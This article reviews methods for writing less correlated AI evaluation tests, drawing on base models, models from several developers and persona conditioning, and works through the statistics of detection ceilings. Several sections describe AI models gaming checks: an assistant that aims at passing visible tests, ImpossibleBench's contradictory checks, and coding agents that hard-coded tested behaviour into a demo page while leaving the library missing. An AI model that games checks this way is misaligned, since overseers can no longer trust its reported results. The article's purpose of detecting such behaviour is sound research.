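# Base models, models from several developers, and personas as sources of less correlated AI tests

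## Why tests written by one model tend to miss the same things

Companies, universities and government institutes test how language models behave, such as whether they flatter users or write code that works. A test is a prompt or a simulated conversation, plus a way to judge the response. Language models now write many of these tests, and in longer ones they also play the user. The model that writes the tests is the *test generator*, and the model being tested is the *target model*.

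Tests written by one model tend to resemble one another, so if the first hundred tests miss a situation, the next nine hundred may well miss it too. Researchers have proposed three remedies. One is to generate tests with base models, which have learned only to continue text, instead of the chat models that most people use. Another is to pool tests from several developers' models. The third is to have a single model write tests from the perspectives of many different people.

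How much the missing situations matter depends on how the model would fail in them. Some of these failures are ordinary errors. A more troubling possibility is that the model has learned the wrong goal but behaves well in every situation the tests include.

### Goals that agree in training

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations, using agents trained on simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored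 the coin and continued to the end of the level, as though its goal had always been to move right.

The reward in this case was correct, so the problem differs from specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in the objective its designers wrote. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) states that a system can pursue an undesired goal even when the specification is correct.

"Move right" is a *proxy goal*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as one whose optimal behaviour is nearly the same as the true goal's in most training situations but differs radically in some new ones. The paper calls a situation "distinguishing" if a model could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal.

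They argue that training may fail to rule out a proxy-following model when distinguishing situations are rare. Total reward in any situation is scaled from 0 to 1, and α is the share of training situations that are distinguishing. A model that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the remaining situations and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most α. Real training never reaches perfection and ends with some small shortfall ε. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at the proxy-following model. But even a small share of distinguishing situations can make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it.

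If two possible goals call for the same action in a test, the result is the same whichever goal the model has, so ten thousand such tests cannot tell the goals apart any better than one can.

### A coding assistant that aims at the checks

For example, a developer might train a coding assistant to write correct code by running some automatic checks on each answer and rewarding the assistant when they pass. That training record fits the goal of writing correct code, but it also fits the goal of passing the visible checks, meaning those the assistant can see or run. On most tasks the easiest way to pass accurate checks is to write correct code, so an assistant with either goal would produce much the same program.

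*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a related problem with an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct. Even if every label in its training data is right, the agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label the human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, so adding more labels of the same kind does not determine which one the agent learns.

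To learn which goal the coding assistant has, a tester must therefore find tasks on which the two goals call for different code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such tasks by taking problems from existing coding benchmarks and altering a check so that it contradicts the written instructions. In one problem, the assistant must write a function that counts certain integers in a range. For one input the right count is 2, but the altered check requires 3. The prompt tells the assistant to put the specification first, so any pass means that the assistant broke the specification.

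Accurate checks can also make the two goals diverge if they cover only part of the job. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library, and scored the result with 222 automatic tests that operated the table through a demo page. In twelve runs, the agents could call those tests while they worked. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them the agent had written at least some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo page and left the matching part of the library unused or missing. The researchers found this by reading the code and then disabling library functions, which did not change the score where the library was unused. They leave open how common the pattern is, and behaviour like this doesn't prove which goal a model has. But it does show the two goals diverging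 on a realistic task, and the near-perfect scores didn't reveal the difference.

Holding some checks back takes fewer resources. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of behaviour, sorts solutions by whether they pass all the checks or only the visible ones. This works only if the held-back checks cover cases that the visible ones miss. If the same writer wrote both sets, they may well have the same gaps.

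### Why models write the tests, and what they leave out

The main reason to let a model write tests is cost. In an early large example, the 2022 paper *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic noted that crowdworkers are slow and expensive, and that suitable existing data is not always available. They had language models write the questions instead, with varying amounts of human help, and produced 154 datasets. Crowdworkers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels. The datasets also led to new findings, including that larger models more often repeat back a user's preferred answer.

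Those are good marks for the questions that the datasets contain. Agreement on labels reveals nothing about the questions that nobody wrote.

Newer tools automate more of the work. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) takes a written description of a behaviour, generates scenarios, plays the user and scores the target. Its developers produced benchmarks for four behaviours on 16 models in only a few days. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) updates a related tool for open-ended audits, which outside groups including the UK AI Security Institute have used. Because tests are now so quick to produce, evaluators can have as many as they like, and the concern becomes what the tests cover rather than how many there are.

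*Coverage* is the share of a stated set of situations, answers, behaviours or faults that a test suite reaches. A *shared omission* is a situation that no test from a generator or pool of generators reaches.

Shared omissions are easiest to see in software testing, because researchers can list in advance what a thorough test should try. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used such a list to check 14,320 tests that four models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. On average, the tests that ran covered true/false inputs more than 93% of the time. They covered missing ("null") inputs in 34.8% of the cases where these applied, empty inputs in 38.8% and negative numbers in 23.8%. The models wrote tests for normal conditions and left error-handling code largely unchecked. Tests for simpler functions had the same gaps.

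Models also tend to keep their habits of style when told to vary them. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three chat models write source texts for translation tests, using prompts that demanded a range of topics, lengths and styles. Each model's texts still resembled one another, even on entirely different topics, more than they resembled the other two models' texts. The experiment used Bemba and Aymara, which have little training data. Xu and colleagues think the effect is minimal in languages with plenty of it, so the result is only weak evidence about tests in English.

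A further problem arises when the generator and the target are the same model. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) discusses a coding agent that tests its own program. If the agent misreads the specification, its code can pass its tests while both are wrong. Even if it reads the specification correctly, it tests only the behaviours it had in mind, so a later change can break other behaviours without failing a test.

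The evaluator's own prompt is another source of shared gaps. Gupta and colleagues compare their tool's starting configuration file, which includes a description of the behaviour and example transcripts, to DNA, because the whole suite grows out of it. In one experiment on political questions, adding charged examples made the generated questions more charged at both ends of the spectrum. If an evaluator testing the coding assistant asks for "tests of whether the assistant cheats when its code fails a check", the generator can write a thousand of these, but it will probably write very few in which the code passes every check and the requested library is missing, because the request is about failed checks.

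### Different words, different situations, different faults

Two tests can differ in their wording, the situation they set up, or the faults they catch. A suite can vary a lot in one of these ways and hardly at all in another, and much confusion about "diverse" tests comes from failing to distinguish the three.

Suppose a generator writes fifty requests for a sorting function, one from a nurse filling a rota, another from a football coach with a league table. The requests look varied, but the assistant faces the same job each time, an easy function with accurate checks. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) noticed something similar in *BARE* when they had a chat model write school maths problems in the voices of different characters. The variety came more from "flavor text" than from the content of the problems.

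Suppose instead that the situations do vary, with requests for database queries, web pages and control software for a lift. If every task comes with accurate, thorough checks, the suite still contains no test that separates the two goals. Similarly, the game CoinRun automatically generates levels with widely varying layouts, but every training level had its coin at the end.

The change that separates the goals can be very small. In Zhong and colleagues' counting problem, the altered check differs from the original by one digit. A measure of textual similarity would rate the two versions as near duplicates, but only the altered one can expose an assistant that aims at the checks. Conversely, a check that contradicts its instructions and a demo page that stands in for a library look nothing alike, yet both may catch the same fault. Once an evaluator has found that fault with one of them, the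 other may add little.

Each kind of variety therefore needs its own measurement. Similarity scores between texts mostly measure wording. To count distinct situations, someone first has to write a list of them. To learn about faults, an evaluator has to run the tests on targets with known faults and see which faults the tests catch. Substituting an easier measurement is risky. Sion and April cite older software research in which the share of a program that a test suite runs was only weakly related to the suite's effectiveness, after controlling for the number of tests.

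### Why a different writer might help

A *base model* has learned only to predict how a text continues. A *chat model* is a base model with further training (post-training) to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a base model learns to simulate the many kinds of people and characters in its training text, and post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. If that is right, tests from a chat model all come from roughly one author, while a base model could produce a student's panicked forum post or a contractor's two-line bug report. However, base models follow instructions poorly and their output is rougher. They may also produce mostly common situations when left to continue text in the usual way.

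A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share an architecture, training data or methods. *Silencer* (2025) attributes differences in models' biases to differences in these things, so tests pooled from several developers' models might cover what one family misses. Gupta and colleagues likewise report that different models interpret the same behaviour differently and propose different scenarios for it. Two copies of one model, by contrast, share training data and biases even when neither sees the other's work. It is harder to say how much independence a second developer's models add, because developers use much of the same public text and train their assistants for similar jobs.

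*Persona conditioning* means telling a model to write as a described person, with a different description for each test or batch. It is the easiest of the three methods to try, since it needs only one model and a list of descriptions. Each description is meant to bring that person's concerns into the test. A security auditor might ask what happens when an input is malformed. Someone in their first week of programming might ask for code with no checks at all, in which case the coding assistant's two goals could call for different responses. Under the persona selection account, the chat model can still simulate other people, which gives this approach some support. It is unclear whether the tests would reflect the auditor's concerns or only the auditor's job title.

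All three approaches still draw on human-written text, and people leave things out too. Shi and colleagues note that their models' tests favored ordinary inputs, a preference earlier researchers had already found in tests written by people. A base model may reproduce that preference faithfully, models from several developers may all have learned it, and a persona may carry it too because it describes a person. People have also had little time to write about some recent situations that matter for AI systems, such as an assistant working overnight with permission to edit its own checks.

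The evaluator's request also stays the same, whoever writes the tests. The evaluator chooses the behaviour to look for, supplies the examples and usually decides which results to keep. If someone had asked a new designer to redo the CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, the layouts would have changed but the coin would have stayed where it was.

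## How tests are written with base models, several models or personas

Suppose an evaluator wants 300 test requests for the coding assistant. Each includes a user's message, any files the user attached, and the checks the assistant can run. Some requests need checks that are incomplete, missing or wrong, so that the evaluator can tell whether the assistant's goal is to write correct code or to pass the visible checks. The evaluator could ask a chat model for "300 varied requests to a coding assistant" and have them within minutes, while using base models, several models or personas takes more work.

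### Posing the test as a document to continue

If the evaluator gives a base model that same instruction, the model may continue with a second instruction or a forum reply complaining about the assignment, because either could come next in a real text. So the evaluator has to write the opening of a document that would naturally continue with a test.

Researchers were generating tests with base models before ChatGPT existed. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes giving a pretrained model a short opening and sampling many continuations. In *No Offense Taken* (2023), researchers reused an opening from the 2022 paper that consisted only of a heading for a list of questions to ask someone. They cut each continuation after its first question mark and discarded any without one. Finding an opening for a new behaviour typically took a few minutes. Most of the tests could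 be poor as long as a few among thousands exposed a failure.

Both projects then put some of the first tests into the prompt as examples and sampled again. *No Offense Taken* used five examples each time and strongly favoured tests that had drawn offensive replies. A test whose reply scored 0.1 higher for offensiveness was about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. This method finds more failures like those already found, but does little to find kinds that the first batch missed.

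Coding tests need a more elaborate document. Zhu and colleagues described the kind of problem they wanted, gave three examples between start and end markers, and finished with another start marker so that the model would write a fourth problem next. An evaluator of the coding assistant might write a mock help-desk export with a line explaining that software teams sent these requests last month, three full requests with their files, and then the heading "Request 4". For conversations, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) laid out the transcript with a label before each turn, ended on the user's label, and cut the output where the model began another turn. Chat models need more instruction. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), they tended to analyse or summarise a text unless the prompt asked them to continue it.

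The examples largely determine what the base model writes, so choosing them is the main decision. With only three, the base model may copy them. Zhu and colleagues saw this with coding questions, where the base model repeated phrases from the examples and its output was less varied than the chat model's. It can also copy structure. If all three sample requests come with a tidy test file, the fourth probably will too, so at least one example should have no checks and another should have a faulty check. Alternatively, the evaluator can collect sixty examples and draw a different three for each test, or put dozens into one prompt so that no single example dominates. Both options require finding many examples, and if a chat model writes them, the prompt will already contain that model's habits.

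### One model, many possible authors

The reason to take this trouble is that a base model's output should vary more. Kang and colleagues explain why with an equation for what a person would write next:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the text so far, u is the next message, and z is everything about the author that the text doesn't record, such as their beliefs, mood and aims. The equation describes drawing an author who could plausibly appear at this point in the text, then drawing a message that author would write. Summing over all possible authors gives the probability of each message.

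A base model learns from text by a huge number of people, and its training loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match how often people wrote each continuation. With representative data and enough training, its output would therefore approach the full mix of what people write. Real models only approximate this, and they reproduce any imbalances in web text.

A mixture of authors can give an evaluator many more requests without checks than a single careful author would. As an invented example, suppose the next author in the help-desk document is a beginner with probability 0.5, a contractor with probability 0.3 and a security auditor with probability 0.2, and that they forget to attach checks 40%, 10% and 5% of the time, respectively. The expected share of requests without checks is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.24, or about 72 of the 300. If a chat model writes all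 the requests as one careful author who forgets the checks 2% of the time, the evaluator can expect six requests without them.

Assistant training pushes the model towards that single author, because developers want an assistant that responds to the same prompt in much the same way each time and in a consistent voice. Kang and colleagues argue that the personality part of z in the equation becomes largely independent of c, so a panicked opening no longer makes a panicked author much more likely.

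The narrowing varies with the model and its training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces it through the training stages of Olmo 3, an openly released model family, and attributes the loss to the model's weights, not to the format of reasoning step by step before answering. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) summarises earlier findings that training on people's preferences narrows a model's output relative to the base model and can amplify preferences that were already dominant. However, experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) show that training on example responses can leave a model's output too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. An evaluator should therefore compare the available base and chat models before assuming that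 the base model will do better.

The mixture also makes rare situations hard to find, because authors appear in proportion to their probability in that document. If one request in 10,000 comes from someone who lets the assistant edit its own checks overnight, 300 tests will contain 0.03 such requests on average. Changing the document, for example to a log of overnight automation jobs, will help much more than drawing extra samples.

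Kang and colleagues mention two further limits. A short description leaves most of a person unspecified, so two runs from it can produce people who contradict each other. Kang and colleagues suggest adding each new trait to the document as it appears, or beginning with a long life story. Base models also struggle to "unknow" things. They make many of the mistakes that real beginners make, but usually less often, so a simulated programmer in their first week on the job may be unrealistically competent.

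### Rewriting the drafts, choosing among them, or training further

Many raw drafts from base models are unusable. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) warn in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* that these drafts may ignore the instruction or contain unsafe content. Kang and colleagues add that base models sometimes go off topic and, in long conversations, lose track of what the speaker wanted. For example, a draft test for the coding assistant might pair a request for one function with checks for another.

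Zhu and colleagues deal with this by having a chat model rewrite each draft separately. In their method, Base-Refine, the chat model corrects errors, clears up ambiguities and brings the style closer to the examples without changing the theme. In one case the base model had answered its own maths problem wrongly, and the chat model clarified the question and fixed the reasoning. The two models can come from different developers, so an evaluator can use an open base model for the drafts and a stronger commercial model for the repairs. By their measure the rewriting barely reduced variety, and they propose using the method unchanged to produce evaluation sets.

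When testing a coding assistant, though, the test may depend on the error. A chat model told to correct errors would probably fix the altered check in the counting problem, and the request would then no longer separate the two goals. The model may also add the edge case that a hurried user forgot to mention. When Samuel and colleagues had people compare 30 rewrites per model with the original drafts, the rewrites fully or partly kept the topic in 93.3% of cases for one model, 86.7% for another and 70% for a third. Keeping the topic is a loose standard, and the "corrected" counting problem would meet it. A safer instruction allows the rewriter to fix only formatting and forbids it to change code or checks or fill in missing information. A script can then confirm that the checks are unchanged.

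Filters can also bring back the chat model's preferences. Samuel and colleagues scored every response with a reward model, which predicts how well a response follows its instruction, and dropped any that scored more than 15% below the average for the chat model's own responses. This makes sense for assistant training data, which they were preparing, but a similar filter applied to users' messages would tend to remove the terse and muddled ones.

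In Kang and colleagues' *tandem* method, the base model writes several candidate messages, and a chat model returns one of them word for word. In one version, the chat model plans what the user believes, wants and intends, then scores the candidates against that plan. In the other, it returns the first candidate that meets every item in a rubric. The returned messages keep most of the base model's variety.

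The chat model's preferences can still affect the tests through the drafts it picks. Suppose 5% of drafts lack checks, and the chat model passes 20% of those and 80% of the rest, because a request without checks looks unfinished. If it always takes the first draft that passes, the share without checks falls to (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8), or about 1.3%. Choosing the highest scorer from a large batch could lower the share further. The rubric should therefore cover whether a real person could have sent the message, but not whether it is clear or complete.

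Selection also wastes a lot of text. With eight drafts per test, the evaluator generates 2,400 drafts to get 300 tests. Kang and colleagues don't let the chat model reject every candidate, which limits the number of drafts but means that a bad batch still yields a bad test.

Training the base model further should leave fewer bad drafts. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, did this with real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They began with 478,498 English conversations and removed near-duplicates, including a template that appeared in as many as 81,196 of them. GPT-4o then summarised what the user wanted in each remaining conversation. The model learned to write the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to recognise when the user would stop. An evaluator needs the summary to steer the model towards a task, but it had to be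 fairly vague because the model only repeats a fully detailed one. Training the larger version, at 8 billion parameters, took 227 hours on four graphics processors.

Because people wrote the messages, this puts back less of the chat model's style than rewriting does. Starting from a base model also matched real users more closely than starting from a chat model. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, extra training moved a model's variety towards the target whether it began too low or too high, which is some further encouragement. But the model learns what ChatGPT's users asked for, and their chats contain few requests that only later products made possible. Its output also needed filtering. For simulated coding and maths conversations, Naous and colleagues barred a few common opening words and discarded repeats and any message under three words or over 25. The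 upper limit suited an experiment about users who explain a task bit by bit, but in a suite for the coding assistant it would rule out anyone who pastes in a specification along with its checks.

All of these methods need access to a base model. The developers of the strongest models mostly offer only chat versions, so evaluators generally use open families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. These can be out of date. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest base model available for *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so it can't write a natural request about a programming tool released after that. A model of that size also needs a lot of hardware to run.

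### Sharing the tests among several developers' models

To pool models from several developers, the evaluator sends ordinary instructions to their chat models and mainly has to decide which model writes which tests. Pooling doesn't require base model weights or mocked-up documents.

Suppose the 300 requests come from 100 short seeds, such as "add a date filter to the sales report", and three models each write one request per seed. Every seed then gets three interpretations, and the evaluator can compare the models fairly because they all used the same seeds. One model's request might include a full set of checks for the date filter, another's might leave out time zones, and a third's might have the user ask for the filter without mentioning checks.

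Drawing the generator at random for each test also gives each model about 100 requests, usually give or take eight. But only two seeds in nine would then get requests from all three models, and one in nine would get all three requests from the same model. Random drawing suits a suite with many seeds and one test for each, where a full split isn't possible. It keeps one model from getting all the database tasks and another all the web pages.

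A router instead sends each seed to the model predicted to cover that seed best. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a router for open-ended questions, using 18 open models from four families. They asked every model to list as many valid answers as it could, up to 50 per question, and scored each list by the total quality of its distinct answers. The 700 training questions alone required 12,600 lists and up to 630,000 answers. They then trained small classifiers to predict, from the question, which model would produce the highest-scoring list.

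The trained router beat the best single model by a modest margin. It took two to three times as long per question, mostly because it often selected larger models. Running all 18 models and keeping the best list used up to 19 times as much computation as the router. When Liu and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for one answer per call, the router trained on lists did worse than the best single model.

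For the coding assistant, the hard part is deciding what makes a generator "best" for a seed. Liu and colleagues took their quality scores from a reward model. A router trained on such scores would favour generators that write varied, polished requests, even if those requests revealed little about the assistant. It would be better to build several assistants with known faults and label each seed with the generator whose requests exposed the most faults. However, the evaluator would then have to run every request on every faulty assistant before training the router. Routing each seed to one model also gives up the three interpretations per seed. Sending it to the top two models, which Liu and colleagues also tried, would keep two.

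Using models from several providers means managing separate accounts, prices and output formats. Someone also has to read each provider's terms, which may restrict security testing or what customers can do with the generated text. Providers also replace their models, which makes a test suite hard to reproduce.

Refusals are a bigger problem because they aren't random. Writing a request that tempts the assistant to edit its own checks can look like helping someone cheat, so one provider's model may refuse. If the evaluator then uses whichever model agrees, the most revealing tests may all come from one model. Recording refusals by seed would at least show where this had happened.

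When pooling disappoints, it is usually because three providers have been paid for three phrasings of the same situation. All the models work from the same seeds and the same brief, so they may all write accurate checks for the date filter. Having one chat model edit all the pooled drafts makes the tests even more alike.

### Writing as a particular person

With personas, the description simply goes in front of the usual instruction, so most of the work lies in getting the descriptions.

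The simplest source of personas is a short list written by hand. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) used four in its tests of harmful behaviour: a political strategist, a historical revisionist, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. GPT-4o rewrote existing test prompts as each person might have phrased them. A fixed list is easy to inspect and reuse, but tests from one persona tend to reflect the same interests. For example, if the yoga instructor writes fifty of the requests to the coding assistant, many will be about class timetables.

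Test writers who need more personas than they want to write by hand can use large collections. The best known is PersonaHub, from Tencent AI Lab. According to *Polypersona* (2025), it contains a billion personas derived from web data, but *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists only 200,000 in the released file. Nemotron-Personas-USA has a million, built from US census statistics. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) draws 1,000 adults from it and treats their age, job and region as background that shapes their routines but doesn't necessarily determine their preferences. The personas in *Synthia* (2025) come from real people's posts on the social network Bluesky.

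A large collection of personas can still have little variety in the ways that matter for a test. *DeepPersona* (2025) describes current synthetic personas as often "shallow and simplistic". A random sample from a census-based collection will also consist mostly of people in ordinary circumstances, since that is what a census records. *Persona Generators* (2026) aims to cover the full range of possible users for a given context rather than reproduce the average population. That range includes hostile and antisocial users, whom chat models usually avoid portraying. For the coding assistant, it might run from people who read every line of code to people who merge anything that passes the tests.

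The evaluator can also have a model invent a persona to suit each seed. In Deng and colleagues' procedure, a chat model reads the seed and proposes a new persona. A judge model then scores the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 for how well they suit the seed, considering their background, behaviour and skills, and whether they would bring an unusual angle. The persona with the higher score is used, and ties go to the new one so that the same persona isn't used too often. This takes four model calls per test, compared with one for a fixed persona.

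A drawback of matching is that it tends to exclude non-experts. A judge that looks for suitable people will tend to give the database seed to a database administrator, who knows to attach good checks, while a florist with the same database might leave them out. To include people like the florist, an evaluator could set aside part of the budget for personas drawn without regard to the seed.

Wherever the personas come from, the evaluator has to choose between experts and ordinary users. Deng and colleagues gave their experts, who were skilled at probing AI systems, a profession, a motive and habits of behaviour. They gave their ordinary users details such as age, city, religion, politics and wealth. In their tests, the experts drew out more failures, while invented ordinary users produced the most varied wording. An expert persona for the coding assistant might be an auditor who suspects that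 it rewrites checks it can't pass. An ordinary one might be a biology student who only looks at whether the graph seems right. The auditor will probably test for a fault the evaluator already suspects, while the student may reveal one that nobody had thought of.

Who writes the descriptions also matters. When Deng and colleagues asked 11 industry practitioners to write personas, ten included themselves, mostly describing their hobbies and personal background. Their descriptions of invented characters focused more on skills and tactics. Practitioners writing in the first person were more reluctant to push towards harmful content, so a team that writes only about itself may get milder tests.

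Sometimes the model ignores part of the description. The *MatrAIx* (2026) project ran 400 controlled trials in which simulated people were supposed to show or suppress a particular behaviour. They did so in 91.5% of the trials and failed in about 34. Chat models can also follow a description too literally. In a travel-planning exercise run by Kang and colleagues, an assistant asked a simulated user how they were doing, and the user replied with a request for outdoor seating.

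More often, though, a persona changes only the surface of the request, as in the fifty requests for a sorting function. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which shallow role descriptions did not help models with their tasks, though details of behaviour could. A persona for the coding assistant should therefore describe which files the person attaches, which checks they run, whether anyone will read the code, and what they tend to forget. To see whether a persona has made any difference, the evaluator can delete the name, job and backstory from a finished request and compare the remaining task and checks with the seed's.

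## Why adding correlated tests stops helping

Suppose the evaluator of the coding assistant has 50 generated tests and could pay for 450 more. Whether the extra tests are worth buying depends on how often they would catch faults that the first 50 miss. Correlated tests tend to catch and miss the same faults.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) defines a test suite's *detection rate* for a faulty program as the chance that at least one test exposes an error in it, then averages this over many faulty programs. If n independent tests each catch a fault with probability p, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the detection rate is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.05, 50 tests would catch a fault 92% of the time, and 500 would almost never miss one.

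Real test suites fall well short of what independent tests would catch. Ma and colleagues collected 270 recent programming contest problems, with about 41 incorrect human submissions for each, and had a language model generate random inputs as tests. Twenty tests caught 77.8% of the wrong solutions, and 50 tests caught 81.1%. If the tests had been independent and every wrong solution equally easy to catch, going from 20 to 50 tests should have raised detection to about 98%.

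### A formula with a ceiling

Ma and colleagues explain the shortfall with a correction that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. A pollster who interviews 500 people in 20 villages learns less than one who interviews 500 people scattered across the country, because neighbours tend to agree. The 500 village interviews provide only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones.

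For tests, let X be the number of tests in the suite that catch a given fault. If the tests are independent, the variance of X is np(1 − p). If each pair of tests has correlation r, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a further r × p(1 − p), so the variance becomes

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The share of tests that catch the fault, X/n, is then exactly as noisy as it would be with a smaller number of independent tests:

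effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, the effective number of tests approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. Ma and colleagues substitute this effective number into the formula for independent tests, which gives a detection rate of about 1 − (1 − p)^(effective number). The detection rate therefore levels off near 1 − (1 − p)^(1/r), however many tests the evaluator adds.

With p = 0.05 and r = 0.05, 50 tests count as 14.5 independent ones and catch about 52% of faults. Five hundred tests count as 19.3 and catch 63%, so the extra 450 add the equivalent of fewer than five independent tests. The ceiling is 64% however many tests are added, but it rises to about 92% if r falls to 0.02. On this account, a modest drop in correlation helps more than any number of extra tests, which would be a strong argument for changing who writes the tests.

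### Slow gains and real omissions

The formula's last step is its weak point because Kish's correction is about variance, while detection depends on the probability that X is exactly zero. Two suites can have the same average and variance but very different chances of catching nothing. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they use an approximation whose accuracy depends on how the tests' detection chances and correlations are distributed.

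Suppose the generator writes each test separately, and some faults are easier to catch than others. Each test might have a 20% chance of catching one fault and a 1% chance of catching another. For any particular fault, the tests are independent. But if someone picks a fault at random, the tests' results are correlated, because a fault that the first test misses is more likely to be hard to catch. The correlation r equals the variance of these chances across faults, divided by p(1 − p).

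A common way to model such variation is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The one with an average of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.05 has parameters 0.95 and 18.05. In that distribution, nearly a fifth of faults have less than a 1% chance of being caught by any one test. The exact formula for the probability that all n tests miss a random fault gives detection of about 72% at 50 tests and 96% at 500. Detection keeps rising toward 100% as tests are added, and in a large suite, doubling the number of tests roughly halves the share of faults missed.

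Suppose instead that the generator can never catch 49% of the faults, and catches each of the rest with a probability of 9.75% per test. The average and the correlation are both still 0.05, but adding tests can't raise detection above 51%.

| Number of tests | Independent tests | Ma and colleagues' formula | Chances follow a beta distribution | 49% of faults out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 30% | 34% | 33% |
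| 50 | 92% | 52% | 72% | 51% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 63% | 96% | 51% |
| No limit | 100% | 64% | 100% | 51% |

So p and r don't determine whether or where detection levels off. Ma and colleagues call their result an approximate upper bound, but the beta case far exceeds it. With ten tests the last two columns are almost the same, so an evaluator who had run only a small suite could hardly tell which case applied.

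Adding tests stops helping entirely only when the generator never reaches the remaining faults, which happens because of shared omissions. Otherwise, more tests still help, but slowly. If a request that reveals a fault turns up once in 1,000 tests, a suite of 50 has a 5% chance of including it, a suite of 500 has a 39% chance and a suite of 5,000 has a 99% chance. The evaluator can therefore find the fault by paying for many more tests, unless the evaluator's prompt keeps the generator from ever writing such a request. In that case, 5,000 tests will do no better than 50.

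In practice, a situation that comes up once in ten million tests is effectively omitted for anyone who can run only 5,000.

Ma and colleagues report that detection in their experiments flattened out below 100%, following the trend their formula predicts. But if detection were still rising slowly, the curve could also look flat on an ordinary chart long before it reached 100%. Between 20 and 50 tests, the share of wrong solutions that the suite missed fell from 22.2% to 18.9%, a cut of about 15% for 2.5 times as many tests. If that pattern continued, halving the misses would take about 56 times as many tests.

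They also have some evidence that the missed faults were not especially hard to catch. When they gave the model an analysis of people's correct solutions to each problem and had it write tests based on that, 50 tests caught 88.0% of the wrong solutions, compared with 81.1% for 50 random tests. At least some of the apparent plateau came from how the model had been choosing its tests.

### Programs that fail together

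Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s, with programs instead of tests. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Engineers hoped the versions would fail independently, as separate pieces of hardware often do. If they did, two versions that each failed on one input in 1,000 would both fail on only one in a million.

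Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this was too optimistic. They imagined a large population of programmers and asked what proportion of their programs would fail on each possible input. Call this proportion the input's difficulty. If two programmers work entirely separately, the chance that both their programs fail on a particular input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over inputs, this gives

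chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is positive unless every input is equally difficult, in which case it is zero. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. In one set of conditions each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and in another, 60%. If someone picks the conditions at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not 0.25. This happens because the coins share the same conditions, even though neither affects the other.

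Even a difference of 0.01 matters a great deal when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many versions a voting system would need to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, using one plausible spread of difficulties in which a single version fails on two inputs in 10,000. The system would need five versions if failures were independent, but seventeen under their model.

The same mathematics applies to generated tests if "program" becomes "test" and "input" becomes "fault". Opening a fresh session for each test, with no access to earlier ones, makes the tests separate in Eckhardt and Lee's sense. The tests will still be correlated across faults, because the same faults are hard for that generator every time. A voting system gets an input wrong whenever most of its versions do, so adding versions doesn't help with inputs that most programmers get wrong. A test suite does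 better because it needs only one test to catch a fault, so it permanently misses only the faults that every test misses.

Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation figure could describe how failures coincide, because the chance of a joint failure probably varies from input to input. The ceiling formula has the same problem because it also relies on a single correlation figure.

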